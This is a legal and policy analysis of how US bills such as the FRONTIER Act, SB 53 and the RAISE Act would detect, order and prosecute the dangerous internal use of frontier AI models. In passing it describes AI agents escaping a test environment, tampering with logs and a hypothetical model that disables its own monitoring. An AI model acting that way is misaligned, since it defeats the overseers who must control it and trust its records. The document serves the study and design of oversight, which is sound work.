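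The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself isn't near. Commerce could argue that a model capable of evading control presents such a risk every day it runs. A developer would reply that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless, and a court might agree.

The required size of the potential harm limits the power more. No known loss from the Hugging Face break-in comes close to $1 billion, and nobody was hurt. To stop OpenAI's tests in July, the Secretary would have needed evidence that the agents might cause far greater harm. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic cosponsor, responded to the incident by seeking new wording on keeping models contained (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

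An order can be limited to certain people, purposes or channels of access, or apply only while specified safeguards are missing. Commerce could forbid the invented developer's agents to change training code unless a separate system monitored them, without restricting the 3,000 coders. In the order, Commerce must identify the model, describe the dangerous activity with reasonable particularity, set a timeline for compliance and state what would lead it to lift the order. These details give a defendant much better notice than a word like "extensively".

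Unless Commerce decides otherwise, the order also covers versions that the company makes by retraining, compressing or merging the original model, and new models that it trains "in substantial part" on the original's outputs or weights after receiving the order. This deals with most of the problem of constantly changing internal systems. Lawyers would still argue over what "substantial" means, and the order would not automatically cover an imitation that the company finished the day before receiving it, though Commerce could add that model by name.

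### From provisional to final order

Commerce must start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, Commerce must normally give the developer notice, some form of hearing and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip those steps by explaining in writing why the danger leaves no time for them, but must offer the chance to fix the problem promptly after the order.

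If the developer asks for a full hearing on the last possible day, the calendar looks like this:

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Commerce serves the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 10 | The developer requests an expedited hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for Commerce to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses unless Commerce renews it |

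The provisional order can end before the 45-day limit, which is the only limit the sponsors' summary mentions. If the developer requests a hearing on day 2 and Commerce decides on day 12, the order lapses on day 19, a week after the decision. If nobody requests a hearing, Commerce can issue a final order as soon as the ten days have passed.

The deadlines put pressure on the government to act quickly. Commerce cannot issue a final order while a hearing request is undecided or after the provisional order has lapsed, and it cannot issue a second provisional order against similar work without materially different facts. If officials are slow, the developer may resume work on day 45 even if the danger remains.

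At the hearing, Commerce must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information it relied on. The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but it is probably a lower standard than the balance of probabilities. The Secretary can also choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order judges it.

To issue a final order, Commerce must make a written finding that gives its factual basis and main reasons. If Commerce has published methods for measuring the risk, it must apply them and include the results. The order lasts 90 days. Commerce can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. The developer can ask Commerce to lift an order at any stage, and Commerce must answer within 14 days.

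No court can review or suspend a provisional order before the final order, except to hear a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which can suspend or overturn the order if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Filing the suit doesn't suspend the order. The court has to set a schedule within ten days, but the bill sets no deadline for its decision. The loser has 30 days to appeal.

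### The penalties, and whom an order binds

Suppose Commerce gives the invented developer until day 5 to shut down its agents, and the company keeps them running from day 5 to day 24. Each day is a separate violation for the civil penalty, with a maximum of $10 million per day, so the 20 days could cost the company up to $200 million. The government wouldn't have to prove any mental state. It could also get an injunction without having to show, as is usually required, that money would be an inadequate remedy.

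The crime is wilfully violating an order, or wilfully directing, inducing or procuring a violation. It carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. Each day counts separately only for the civil penalty, so if a prosecutor charged 20 violations, the defence could argue that there was one long violation, which would reduce the maximum fine under the bill from $20 million to $1 million. The bill should specify how to count criminal violations. For a large company, the civil penalty would matter much more than a criminal fine of either size, and the criminal provision is important mainly because it threatens people with prison.

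An order binds the developer, its affiliates and their successors. It also binds anyone who has actual notice of the order and acts in concert with them in the forbidden work. The bill doesn't mention employees, so the engineer would fall into this last group and would have to obey the order only if she knew about it. In that case, the civil penalty of up to $10 million a day would apply to her as well as to the company, which seems excessive for an employee following instructions.

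Several definitions need work before they could safely support a prosecution. In the sponsors' July print, every test for an "affiliate" depends on control through an intermediary. Read literally, the definition excludes a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. The definition of "frontier developer" refers to a "subsection (l)", but that section is divided into numbered paragraphs and has no such subsection. A judge would probably work out what Congress meant, but a wrong cross-reference can get a charge dismissed, as happened with the ricin charge.

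The definition of "frontier developer" also covers only companies that have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Section 8 would not cover a company that bought a finished model before any order and only ran it, unless the company had trained a frontier model of its own. New York's amended law has a similar gap.

Wilfulness suits this offence well because an executive who has read an order served by Commerce can hardly claim not to know that the work is unlawful. In *Cheek*, the tax case mentioned earlier, the Supreme Court allowed a defence based on a sincere misunderstanding of the law, but not one based on a belief that the law was unconstitutional. By the same reasoning, a vice-president who honestly thought that an order didn't cover a new model might have a defence, but one who understood the order and thought it invalid probably would not.

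### Challenging an order after breaking it

The FRONTIER Act forbids courts to re-examine the validity of a final order in an enforcement action, including a criminal trial. The vice-president could therefore go to prison for breaking an order without the trial court considering whether Commerce had good grounds for it.

A wartime case supports such a rule. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the government prosecuted meat dealers for selling beef above the maximum price. Congress had required anyone who objected to a price regulation to protest to the price administrator within 60 days and then go to a special court. The dealers had not done so, and the Supreme Court held that they could not challenge the regulation at their trial. The Court relied heavily on the other route Congress had given them to challenge it. Justice Rutledge dissented, arguing that Congress should not make courts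 enforce a rule while forbidding them to consider whether it was valid.

*Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978) gave defendants a narrow way around laws that bar them from challenging a regulation during a criminal trial. The government charged a demolition company with breaking a federal asbestos rule. The Clean Air Act barred such challenges to an "emission standard", but the Court let the company argue that the rule was not an emission standard because it only told workers how to carry out a demolition. Justice Powell added that the decision in *Yakus* might have depended on the war.

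Under the FRONTIER Act, a defendant could likewise argue that a document was not a "final order", for example because the provisional order had already lapsed or the Secretary had made no written finding. But the defendant could not argue that the Secretary had misread the evidence. A developer would have to make that argument in the Washington court, which would review the order under a standard that favours the government.

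This limit would probably survive for final orders. The developer gets a hearing and then review by a court, which is at least as much as the meat dealers had. Courts enforce a similar rule for their own injunctions. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld the contempt convictions of civil rights marchers who had defied a constitutionally doubtful injunction without first asking a court to lift it. An emergency order, however, would come from a cabinet secretary rather than a judge.

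Provisional orders are more vulnerable. If Commerce issues one and lets it lapse, there is never a final order, and on a literal reading no court can review the provisional one. Yet someone who defied it on day 12 could face ten years in prison. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government could not rely conclusively on a deportation order in a criminal case if flaws in the earlier proceeding had prevented judicial review. A defendant would have a good argument that the same principle applies here. The engineer's argument would be even stronger, because only the developer can request the hearing.

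For provisional orders under the FRONTIER Act, Congress could adopt the remedy it created for price regulations in 1944. About three months after *Yakus*, it allowed defendants charged under the price law to seek permission to challenge the regulation in the special court while the criminal case was on hold. Commerce could still stop dangerous work immediately, but nobody would go to prison for violating an order that no judge had examined.

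### Harm and the Hawley–Murphy bill

According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but experts doubt that US law clearly covers rogue agents. A crime triggered by harm fits the White House's preference better than the other options, because it leaves companies free to run their models until harm occurs.

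Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, the day after the Senate hearing. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language news report, describes two kinds of liability, both criminal and civil:

- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.
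- An operator would be liable for knowing that its agent would "recklessly" cause hacking damage or loss.

A company that runs its own model internally is both developer and operator, and this description doesn't require the model to be released. The bill could therefore cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which the current hacking law probably doesn't cover.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard. It adds little to the legal test for developers, because they know their strongest models can hack and test them for it. A conviction would therefore depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI could point to its isolated test environment, and a prosecutor would point to the monitoring system that OpenAI had not been running on those tests. A jury could reasonably convict or acquit. That uncertainty may be acceptable in a damages case, but it is an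 uncomfortable basis for imprisoning someone who made an honest mistake during a safety test.

The liability for operators is harder to interpret because the reported version mixes knowledge with recklessness. If operators must know that their agent will cause damage, prosecutors would almost never succeed. If they only have to know that they are running an agent and disregard a serious risk of damage, Kajunju's argument about repeated incidents becomes powerful. A small change in wording in a summary, especially a translated one, can change which mental state the offense seems to require, so anyone judging the bill needs the exact wording of the provision.

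The same caution applies to enforcement. 葉 reports that the bill would let state attorneys general, as well as the US attorney general, prosecute operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences. States ordinarily enforce federal statutes through civil suits, so letting them bring federal criminal charges would be a major change.

Johnson reports that Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, doubts that amending the hacking law would necessarily help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could partly meet his concern by making the law cover anyone who recklessly runs software that breaks into computers, whether or not the software is AI. That would also avoid arguments about what counts as an agent. But it might affect security researchers. The department has tried not to prosecute them when they act in good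 faith, a policy Bailey helped to develop.

A harm trigger also makes liability depend on luck. Two companies could run the same model with the same poor safeguards, and only the one whose agents escaped would have committed a crime. Luck already affects punishment elsewhere in criminal law. A reckless driver who kills someone faces a far heavier sentence than one who hurts nobody, but both have committed an offence. If Congress adopted only a harm trigger, a developer whose agents were contained by chance would have no reason under that law to improve its safeguards.

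A prosecution after a permanent loss of control would also come too late, and a slow concentration of power might never produce an identifiable victim.

### From the engineer to the executive

Murphy wants executives to face prison if their companies' agents cause damage, according to 葉. But if "operator" means whoever runs the agent, the word fits the engineer using it better than the vice-president who gave her access. Federal law already treats a person who intentionally helps with or causes a crime as if they had committed it. Under that rule, the prosecutor would have to show that the vice-president wanted the unlawful act to happen, which is difficult when the crime is a break-in that no human intended.

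The FRONTIER Act handles this better. It expressly criminalizes directing, inducing or procuring a violation, so an executive who told staff to ignore an order would be an obvious defendant. The wording is weaker against an executive who did nothing. Suppose the vice-president approved the agents' access in May, Commerce served its order in June, and she then left the access in place without telling anyone or giving any instruction. A prosecutor could argue that she took part in the continuing violation, but a clear duty to withdraw access would make the case much simpler.

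Congress could go further and hold senior people liable because of their position alone. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after rats contaminated food in a company warehouse. The government had to show that he had the authority to prevent the violation, but not that he took part in it. Park was fined $250. A ten-year sentence for an equally uninvolved executive would be much harder to justify, and it would do little to deter executives who did not know anything was wrong.

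A better approach would require each developer to name an officer with the power to shut the model down and the duty to carry out any order. Commerce could serve orders on the officer directly. The officer would commit a crime by wilfully failing to act, and so would anyone who wilfully obstructed the shutdown. An engineer would be liable only if she knew of the order and knew that her own work violated it. This approach would also make it easier to assign liability when agents keep working for hours without any human act, because the offence would be the officer's failure to stop them.

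### Which proposals reach internal use

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was still at an early stage in September. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking record from early that month, shows that sponsors introduced the bill on July 23, the House referred it to two committees that day, and no action had followed. In August, Kelley reported that Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to debate and amend it in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. No later vote on the FRONTIER Act is known, and the bill will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it.

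The draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in the Senate would, on its reported terms, directly block only release, but it could still affect internal work. The senators were considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If those steps included precautions during internal testing, the secretary could ask about them, but this power would not allow the secretary to stop a model from running. The draft would also override state AI laws, Stan reports, so it could remove state duties on internal use without replacing them with a federal ban.

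As reported, Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October, also concerns release. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block the release of a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping human control. The FRONTIER Act has very similar thresholds but also lets Commerce restrict internal use.

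Six weeks later, Amodei called for a government power to block training and internal use as well. Either Anthropic's position had widened or the October reports were incomplete. A legislator who starts from the October draft should check whether its operative clause covers internal use, because a power to block only release would not stop a company from using the same dangerous model for its own research.

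## Detecting and proving use that no outsider sees

When the invented developer's 20,000 agents start work on its next model on 1 June, nobody outside the company has any reason to notice, because no product goes on sale and the data centre was already busy. Officials will learn of the work only if the company or an employee tells them, or if an outsider with access to the company's records finds it. A prosecutor then has to turn that information into evidence.

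### The circularity argument

Kwon and Casper argue that internal use breaks the normal sequence of enforcement. A regulator usually establishes that an activity falls under the law, demands information about it, checks whether the company has complied and imposes a penalty if it hasn't. With an internal model, the first step requires inside information, such as how much computing power went into training and what staff use the model for. The company holds that information, and the regulator can't demand it before showing that the law applies.

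Kwon and Casper's main example is the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and model weights on request. The department would need to know which developers to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company with a powerful internal model could break that rule for years, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would expose it.

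The argument is more convincing about models than about companies. Few companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and most of them are well known. An official could already name most of the companies that New York's registration duty will put on a formal list. But the official would not know, for example, that a new model finished training in March or that its agents moved from tests to research in June. A regulator can ask every developer a general question about internal use, but the answers will probably not include such details.

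The legal obstacle is also smaller than it seems from the argument. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency with a statutory power to demand reports can investigate just because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. The Court has said the same of grand juries, which investigate federal crimes. A legislature can therefore remove the need for prior suspicion by letting a regulator question every developer above a threshold. But a prosecutor who has heard nothing about the 20,000 agents can't get a search warrant, because a judge must first find probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is in a particular place.

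### Reports written by the company

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), as enacted, requires a large developer to regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessments it has made of the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally. Because the duty concerns assessments, the summary doesn't have to list models, projects or numbers of agents. The invented developer could truthfully summarise a May review of its coding tools and leave out what began in June.

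Developers must submit summaries every three months or "pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate to the office in writing, without needing its approval. The U.S. House of Representatives bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require a new Commerce official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to agree to any other schedule. Neither text requires developers to submit the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper point out that the California and New York laws give officials no independent way to check what a summary claims.

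*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to disclose evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify it. The two accounts are compatible if California still has to build its means of verification. Ziosi accepts that the state needs better capacity to evaluate models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

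Incident reports arrive faster but cover much less. California allows 15 days after discovery, and New York's amended law allows 72 hours. Under SB 53, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The March finding that the invented model sometimes tries to switch off its monitoring would probably fall under the exception for such tests.

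The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for loss of control and for stolen weights, so an escape like the one from OpenAI's test environment in July would probably be reportable. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This wording helps prosecutors because a company can't delay the start of that period by failing to draw an obvious conclusion from its own alerts.

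Agents that do exactly what their developer wants will never produce an incident, however the law defines one. Incident reports can therefore reveal an accident during internal use but not automated research that is going well.

### Employees who report

An employee could tell officials about the agents on the day the agents start. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

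The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The 50 evaluators would qualify. The engineer who typed the command on 1 June probably would not, although she knows best what happened that day. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reasonably believes the company is breaking a law. But running the agents may be lawful, and she has the least protection when she reports something dangerous but legal.

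Protection also depends on who receives the report. The new section protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority and certain people inside the company. The California Legislature left out the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the summaries and incident reports. An evaluator who reported to that office would have to rely on the general law.

Kwon and Casper note that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but New York's general labour law fills much of the gap. Since 2022 it has protected employees, former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not it is illegal. On that point, employees in New York are better protected than those in California. The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section either. Its clause overriding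 state law concerns audits, incident reports and disclosures by developers, so state whistleblower protections would probably survive.

Many insiders are worried enough to speak up. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. But signing a public appeal with a thousand others is much safer than reporting one's own employer. Automated research also needs fewer people, so there are fewer witnesses as agents do more of the work.

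### Verifiers and regular disclosure

The FRONTIER Act would require a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months to hire a licensed outside verifier, whose work must cover internal use as well as release. The verifier could ask for unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. It would report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, and send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it concluded that inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could then consider an emergency order.

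The right of access does more to reveal hidden use than any of these deadlines. A verifier that regularly read the access records would find 20,000 new agents within days. But the 72 hours start only when the verifier reaches a conclusion, and the developer chooses the verifier, so a verifier that wanted to keep its client could delay its conclusion. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules, the threat of losing the licence and a power for Commerce to order an extra assessment at any time.

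The bill also has a drafting gap that would hurt a prosecutor. Developers and verifiers must keep each report and its supporting material for at least five years, but the list of developer duties that carry a penalty omits this one. The list does include the adjacent subsection, which lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and imposes no duty on developers, so the U.S. House of Representatives text probably cites the wrong subsection letter. As written, a developer could discard the supporting material without breaking a rule that carries a fine under the penalty section.

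Developers below the $5 billion line would face only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. The first assessments would take time even at the largest companies, because Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules and developers then have a year from the first suitable licence.

In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, as DiMolfetta reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint ARI published in August, describes how this kind of disclosure could work, borrowing from the reports that listed companies send to the US securities regulator. A developer would report on the automation of its research every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a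 material change.

The quarterly filings would rest mainly on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of the agents' output that a person examined. Developers' own estimates, such as how many researchers the agents replace, would only supplement these figures. The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight.

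Of the schemes compared here, only this one directly requires information about the 20,000 agents. Its weak point is the word "material". A company that went from 20 agents to 20,000 overnight could hardly deny a material change, but one that added a few hundred a week might never make a single change large enough to require a filing. A fixed threshold in the rules, such as a doubling of autonomous computing since the last filing, would solve this problem.

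### Records of computing use

Agents can't work without chips, so several authors want companies to account for their computing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company keep a database of all the computing it uses, measured in chip-hours. Each entry would list the type of work, the user and the model, with a separate category for internal use. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a simple delay before internal use can't be enforced without such records being audited, because a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

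Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to check whether a company has moved a third of its computing away from research, but not to find one programme. On the figures used earlier, the 20,000 agents perform 2 × 10^18 operations a second. This would take 2,000 chips running constantly at 10^15 operations a second each, or 8,000 running at a quarter of that speed. For a company with 200,000 chips, a 6% error is 12,000 chips, which is enough to hide the whole programme.

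The individual entries would be more useful in court than the totals, because an entry that records the date, model, user and purpose gives the prosecution most of what it must prove. If the law made false entries an offence, a false entry would be even more useful to the prosecution.

Anthropic publishes measurements of how it allocates computing and how well it oversees its agents. It plans to let outside evaluators, who would also report incidents, check these measurements. All of this is voluntary, so if a company publishes no such figures, outsiders can't infer anything from that.

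### How long the agents could stay unknown

The table applies each scheme to the invented developer as if the scheme were in force. In this scenario, the company is large enough for a verifier and obeys every rule. One agent disables its own monitoring during ordinary work, staff discover this on 20 June, and the event counts as an incident under all three laws.

| Source of information | Starting point | Reaches officials by | Days after 1 June |
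|---|---|---|---|
| Change filing, ARI blueprint | The company recognises a material change on 1 June, a Monday | 5 June | 4 |
| Incident report, New York or FRONTIER Act | Discovery on 20 June | 23 June | 22 |
| Incident report, SB 53 | Discovery on 20 June | 5 July | 34 |
| Internal-use summary, all three laws | Last summary sent on 31 May | 31 August | 91 |
| Verifier's regular report, FRONTIER Act | Last report sent on 31 May | 30 November | 182 |

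The 91-day estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the summary mentions the agents. If it doesn't, and no incident occurs, the next event is the contractor's arrival on 1 September, which might oblige the company to publish a transparency report on the model. The report would disclose the model's existence and intended uses, but not necessarily that the model had been used all summer to build its successor. Under SB 53 alone, a company could comply fully and never disclose the agents' work.

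The estimate of 182 days for the verifier is pessimistic, since a competent verifier would notice the agents long before its next regular report. An evaluator who felt morally obliged to report the use could make every figure in the table irrelevant by calling the attorney general on 2 June.

### Enforcement in 2026

There is no known prosecution or penalty for internal use as such, under SB 53 or any other law. New York's act doesn't take effect until January 2027, and California's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers aren't due until then either. Those reports will be anonymized and aggregated.

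The closest action by a government agency came under older law. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation, and CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents. These might well describe internal models. But the agency is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that says nothing about an internal model has not obviously deceived a consumer. The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is private and concerns the break-ins, not the companies' internal use of their models.

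### What the prosecution has to prove about the use

The prosecutor must show at least that a particular model ran, what the company was using it for, and who allowed it.

| Point | Best evidence | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| This model ran on these dates | Server and job-scheduling logs; a digital fingerprint of the weights | Deleted or altered logs; a model that changed every day |
| A particular person started it | Account records; testimony | Shared accounts; agents that start other agents |
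| The purpose was research on a successor, not testing | The agents' written instructions; project plans; code that staff accepted | Mixed purposes; work labelled "evaluation" |
| Someone in authority allowed it | Access grants; approvals; messages | Spoken approval; a broad permission given months earlier |

The first evidence to examine is the company's logs. If they record a model's digital fingerprint each time it starts, a prosecutor can identify exactly which version ran on 1 June, even if staff have retrained the model since. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the model's file, and changing even one of the model's weights changes it. Federal evidence rules let an expert certify such records in writing, so the prosecution may not need to call an engineer just to introduce them. The defence can still dispute their accuracy.

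METR reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had gaps, and OpenAI says it now monitors every evaluation and reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. OpenAI's agents interfered with logs this summer, so a record that the agents could edit is weak evidence of what they did. Logs are much stronger evidence if the company stores them on a separate system where neither the agents nor their users can change them.

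The purpose of a task should be easier to prove when an AI agent does the work than when people do. Human researchers settle a lot in conversation, but an agent needs written instructions, and an instruction like "raise the new model's coding score" is hard to present as a safety test. A careful company might still include some evaluation in every task, and whether that helped would depend on the statute's wording.

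Investigators can work up from the engineer to her superiors by tracing who authorized the use. The access grant shows who gave the agents permission to change training code, and messages may show why. If the vice-president approved it only in conversation, the case against the vice-president depends on testimony from the research manager or the engineer, both of whom may refuse to testify for fear of being prosecuted themselves. Prosecutors can respond by granting immunity, most obviously to the engineer. The company may also claim that its lawyers' discussions of the project are privileged. That privilege covers communications made to obtain legal advice, but copying a server log to a lawyer wouldn't make the log privileged.

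All this assumes that the records still exist. SB 53 requires a developer to keep for five years any information it redacts from its published documents, but it does not require the developer to log internal use or keep the logs. A company could lawfully delete the June records in July as a matter of routine. But once it foresees a federal investigation, destroying the records to obstruct that investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

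The cost of storage is a poor reason to delete the logs. At 100 tokens a second each and about four bytes a token, the agents produce roughly 0.7 terabytes of text a day, or 250 terabytes a year, which a company with a data centre can easily store. The bigger objection to keeping the logs is security, because a complete record of how a company builds its models would be worth stealing.

### Inspections without a warrant

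A regulator may wait a long time for a tip, so a legislature might want inspectors to check logs routinely. *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) limits how it can do that. Los Angeles required hotels to keep guest registers and show them to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could be jailed for up to six months. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because it gave owners no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker prior to facing punishment.

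The duty to keep the registers was not in question, and the Court did not require a warrant for every inspection. The city could have used an administrative subpoena, which an officer can issue without probable cause and the owner can ask a judge to block. If the officer feared that the owner would tamper with the register, he could guard it until the judge decided.

The Supreme Court recognises an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries, which inspectors may enter without a warrant under rules that limit their discretion. It has listed only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Although governments have licensed hotels for centuries, the Court held that they did not qualify, partly because running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to the public. Congress could argue that frontier AI does pose such a risk. A drafter shouldn't rely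 on that argument, because the industry has no history of close regulation and experts disagree about the risk.

Regulators could still carry out a routine inspection of a data centre with a special kind of warrant. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety case, the Court held that inspectors can get one without evidence that anyone has broken the law, if they show that they chose the business under a neutral general plan. But under *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978), a case about a fire at a furniture shop, officials who have found probable cause and want to go back for evidence of a crime need an ordinary criminal warrant. An AI regulator would have to hand the case over at that stage, and a good statute would set out how.

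Using private verifiers might not avoid these limits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules had actively encouraged them. The FRONTIER Act goes further by compelling access, with a penalty of up to $1 million a day for refusal. It is legally safer than the Los Angeles rule because the attorney general would have to sue for the money, and a judge would hear the company's objections first. But the penalty could build up during the dispute, so the bill should let the company seek an early ruling.

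Any such ruling takes time, and a digital log is easier to destroy in the meantime than a hotel register, which an officer can guard in person. The statute would therefore need to require the company to preserve the log from the moment it receives the demand.

### Records that incriminate people

Employees, unlike their company, can refuse to incriminate themselves. Two Supreme Court decisions largely defeat the objection they might raise that mandatory logs force them to create evidence against themselves.

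In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination didn't protect sales records that wartime price controls required a fruit wholesaler to keep. The government had made him hand over the records and then prosecuted him under those controls. Later cases limited the rule to records that the government requires for an essentially regulatory purpose, that the business would customarily keep, and that have a public aspect. Server logs and access records fit the rule well, since developers already keep them for their own reasons.

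The rule doesn't extend to laws that in effect require criminals to identify themselves. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), a professional gambler could not be punished for failing to register and pay a tax on gambling, because he would have been admitting to conduct that nearly every state banned. If Congress made all internal use of a frontier model a crime and also required individuals to report it, anyone prosecuted for not reporting would have a strong defence under *Marchetti*. If internal use stayed lawful after notice, giving notice would not mean admitting to a crime.

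In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the president of two companies that he controlled argued that producing their books would itself be testimony against him. The Court held that someone who keeps a company's records acts for the company and can't refuse to produce them on the ground that doing so would incriminate him. But prosecutors may not tell the jury that he handed them over. The vice-president would therefore have to surrender the approvals stored in her company account, and the prosecutor could use their contents against her.

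Private notes and documents held by former employees are harder to obtain. A diary that the vice-president keeps for herself is not a company record. Appeals courts disagree about whether former employees can refuse to produce company documents they took with them. A law requiring the company to keep the important records itself would prevent most of these disputes.

### Making silence the offence

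The most promising remedy is to require an act that officials can see and punish failure to do it. The dated notice suggested earlier would work if it named the model and the developer also had to log the model's use automatically. The crime would be knowingly failing to file the notice or keep the logs, or falsifying either. The possible penalties Kwon and Casper list include personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. ARI proposes penalising knowingly false statements and missing records, while protecting a company that corrects its own mistakes in good faith.

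US banking law has worked this way for decades. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and anyone who wilfully breaks the reporting rules can go to prison for up to five years, even if the cash came from a legitimate business. Prosecutors therefore have to prove the reporting violation, but not an underlying crime such as drug dealing. People soon began splitting their deposits to stay under the limit, and Congress made that a crime in 1986. AI developers would be similarly tempted to divide agents among projects or affiliates, so the notice rule should count those agents together.

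The comparison with banks fails in one important respect, because a developer would report on itself, while a bank reports on its customers and usually has little to gain from hiding them. A cloud company that rents chips to the developer could file a second report on the amount of computing, but there is no outside company to do this when the developer owns the data centre.

A useful notice would identify the model by its fingerprint, state the purposes and the maximum number of agents, and name the officer who approved the work. The company would file again before exceeding any of those limits. Otherwise, a developer could announce once that it would use all its models for research and coding, and never file again. The company could also send the regulator a fingerprint of each day's logs. The fingerprints would not reveal what the logs contained, but they would no longer match if anyone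 later changed the logs.

For the invented developer, this would mean that either officials knew about the agents before 1 June or the company was committing an offence from that day.

Knowledge should be part of the offence for constitutional reasons too. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because nobody had shown that she knew or probably knew of the duty. A junior engineer could use that defence, though an officer whose job is to file the notices hardly could.

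Companies should keep the logs for at least as long as prosecution is possible. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, so the logs for the 20,000 agents would come to about 1.3 petabytes of text. The law would also need to allow for accidental gaps, since servers crash and logging software fails. A duty to report any gap within a few days would distinguish a company that lost an afternoon's records from one that lost a month's.

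None of this would catch a company that ran a secret cluster with no logs and filed nothing. Inspectors could compare its purchases of chips and electricity with its records, but they might miss the 2,000 to 8,000 chips the agents need, which are a small part of a large data centre. The company would still need technicians to build the cluster, researchers to use its results and managers to hide the cost, and any of them could report it. A notice law would give them something definite to report, since an engineer can check whether her project has a notice far more easily than she can judge whether it poses a catastrophic risk. The whistleblower protection should therefore cover every employee and contractor who reports a missing or false notice, not only safety staff.
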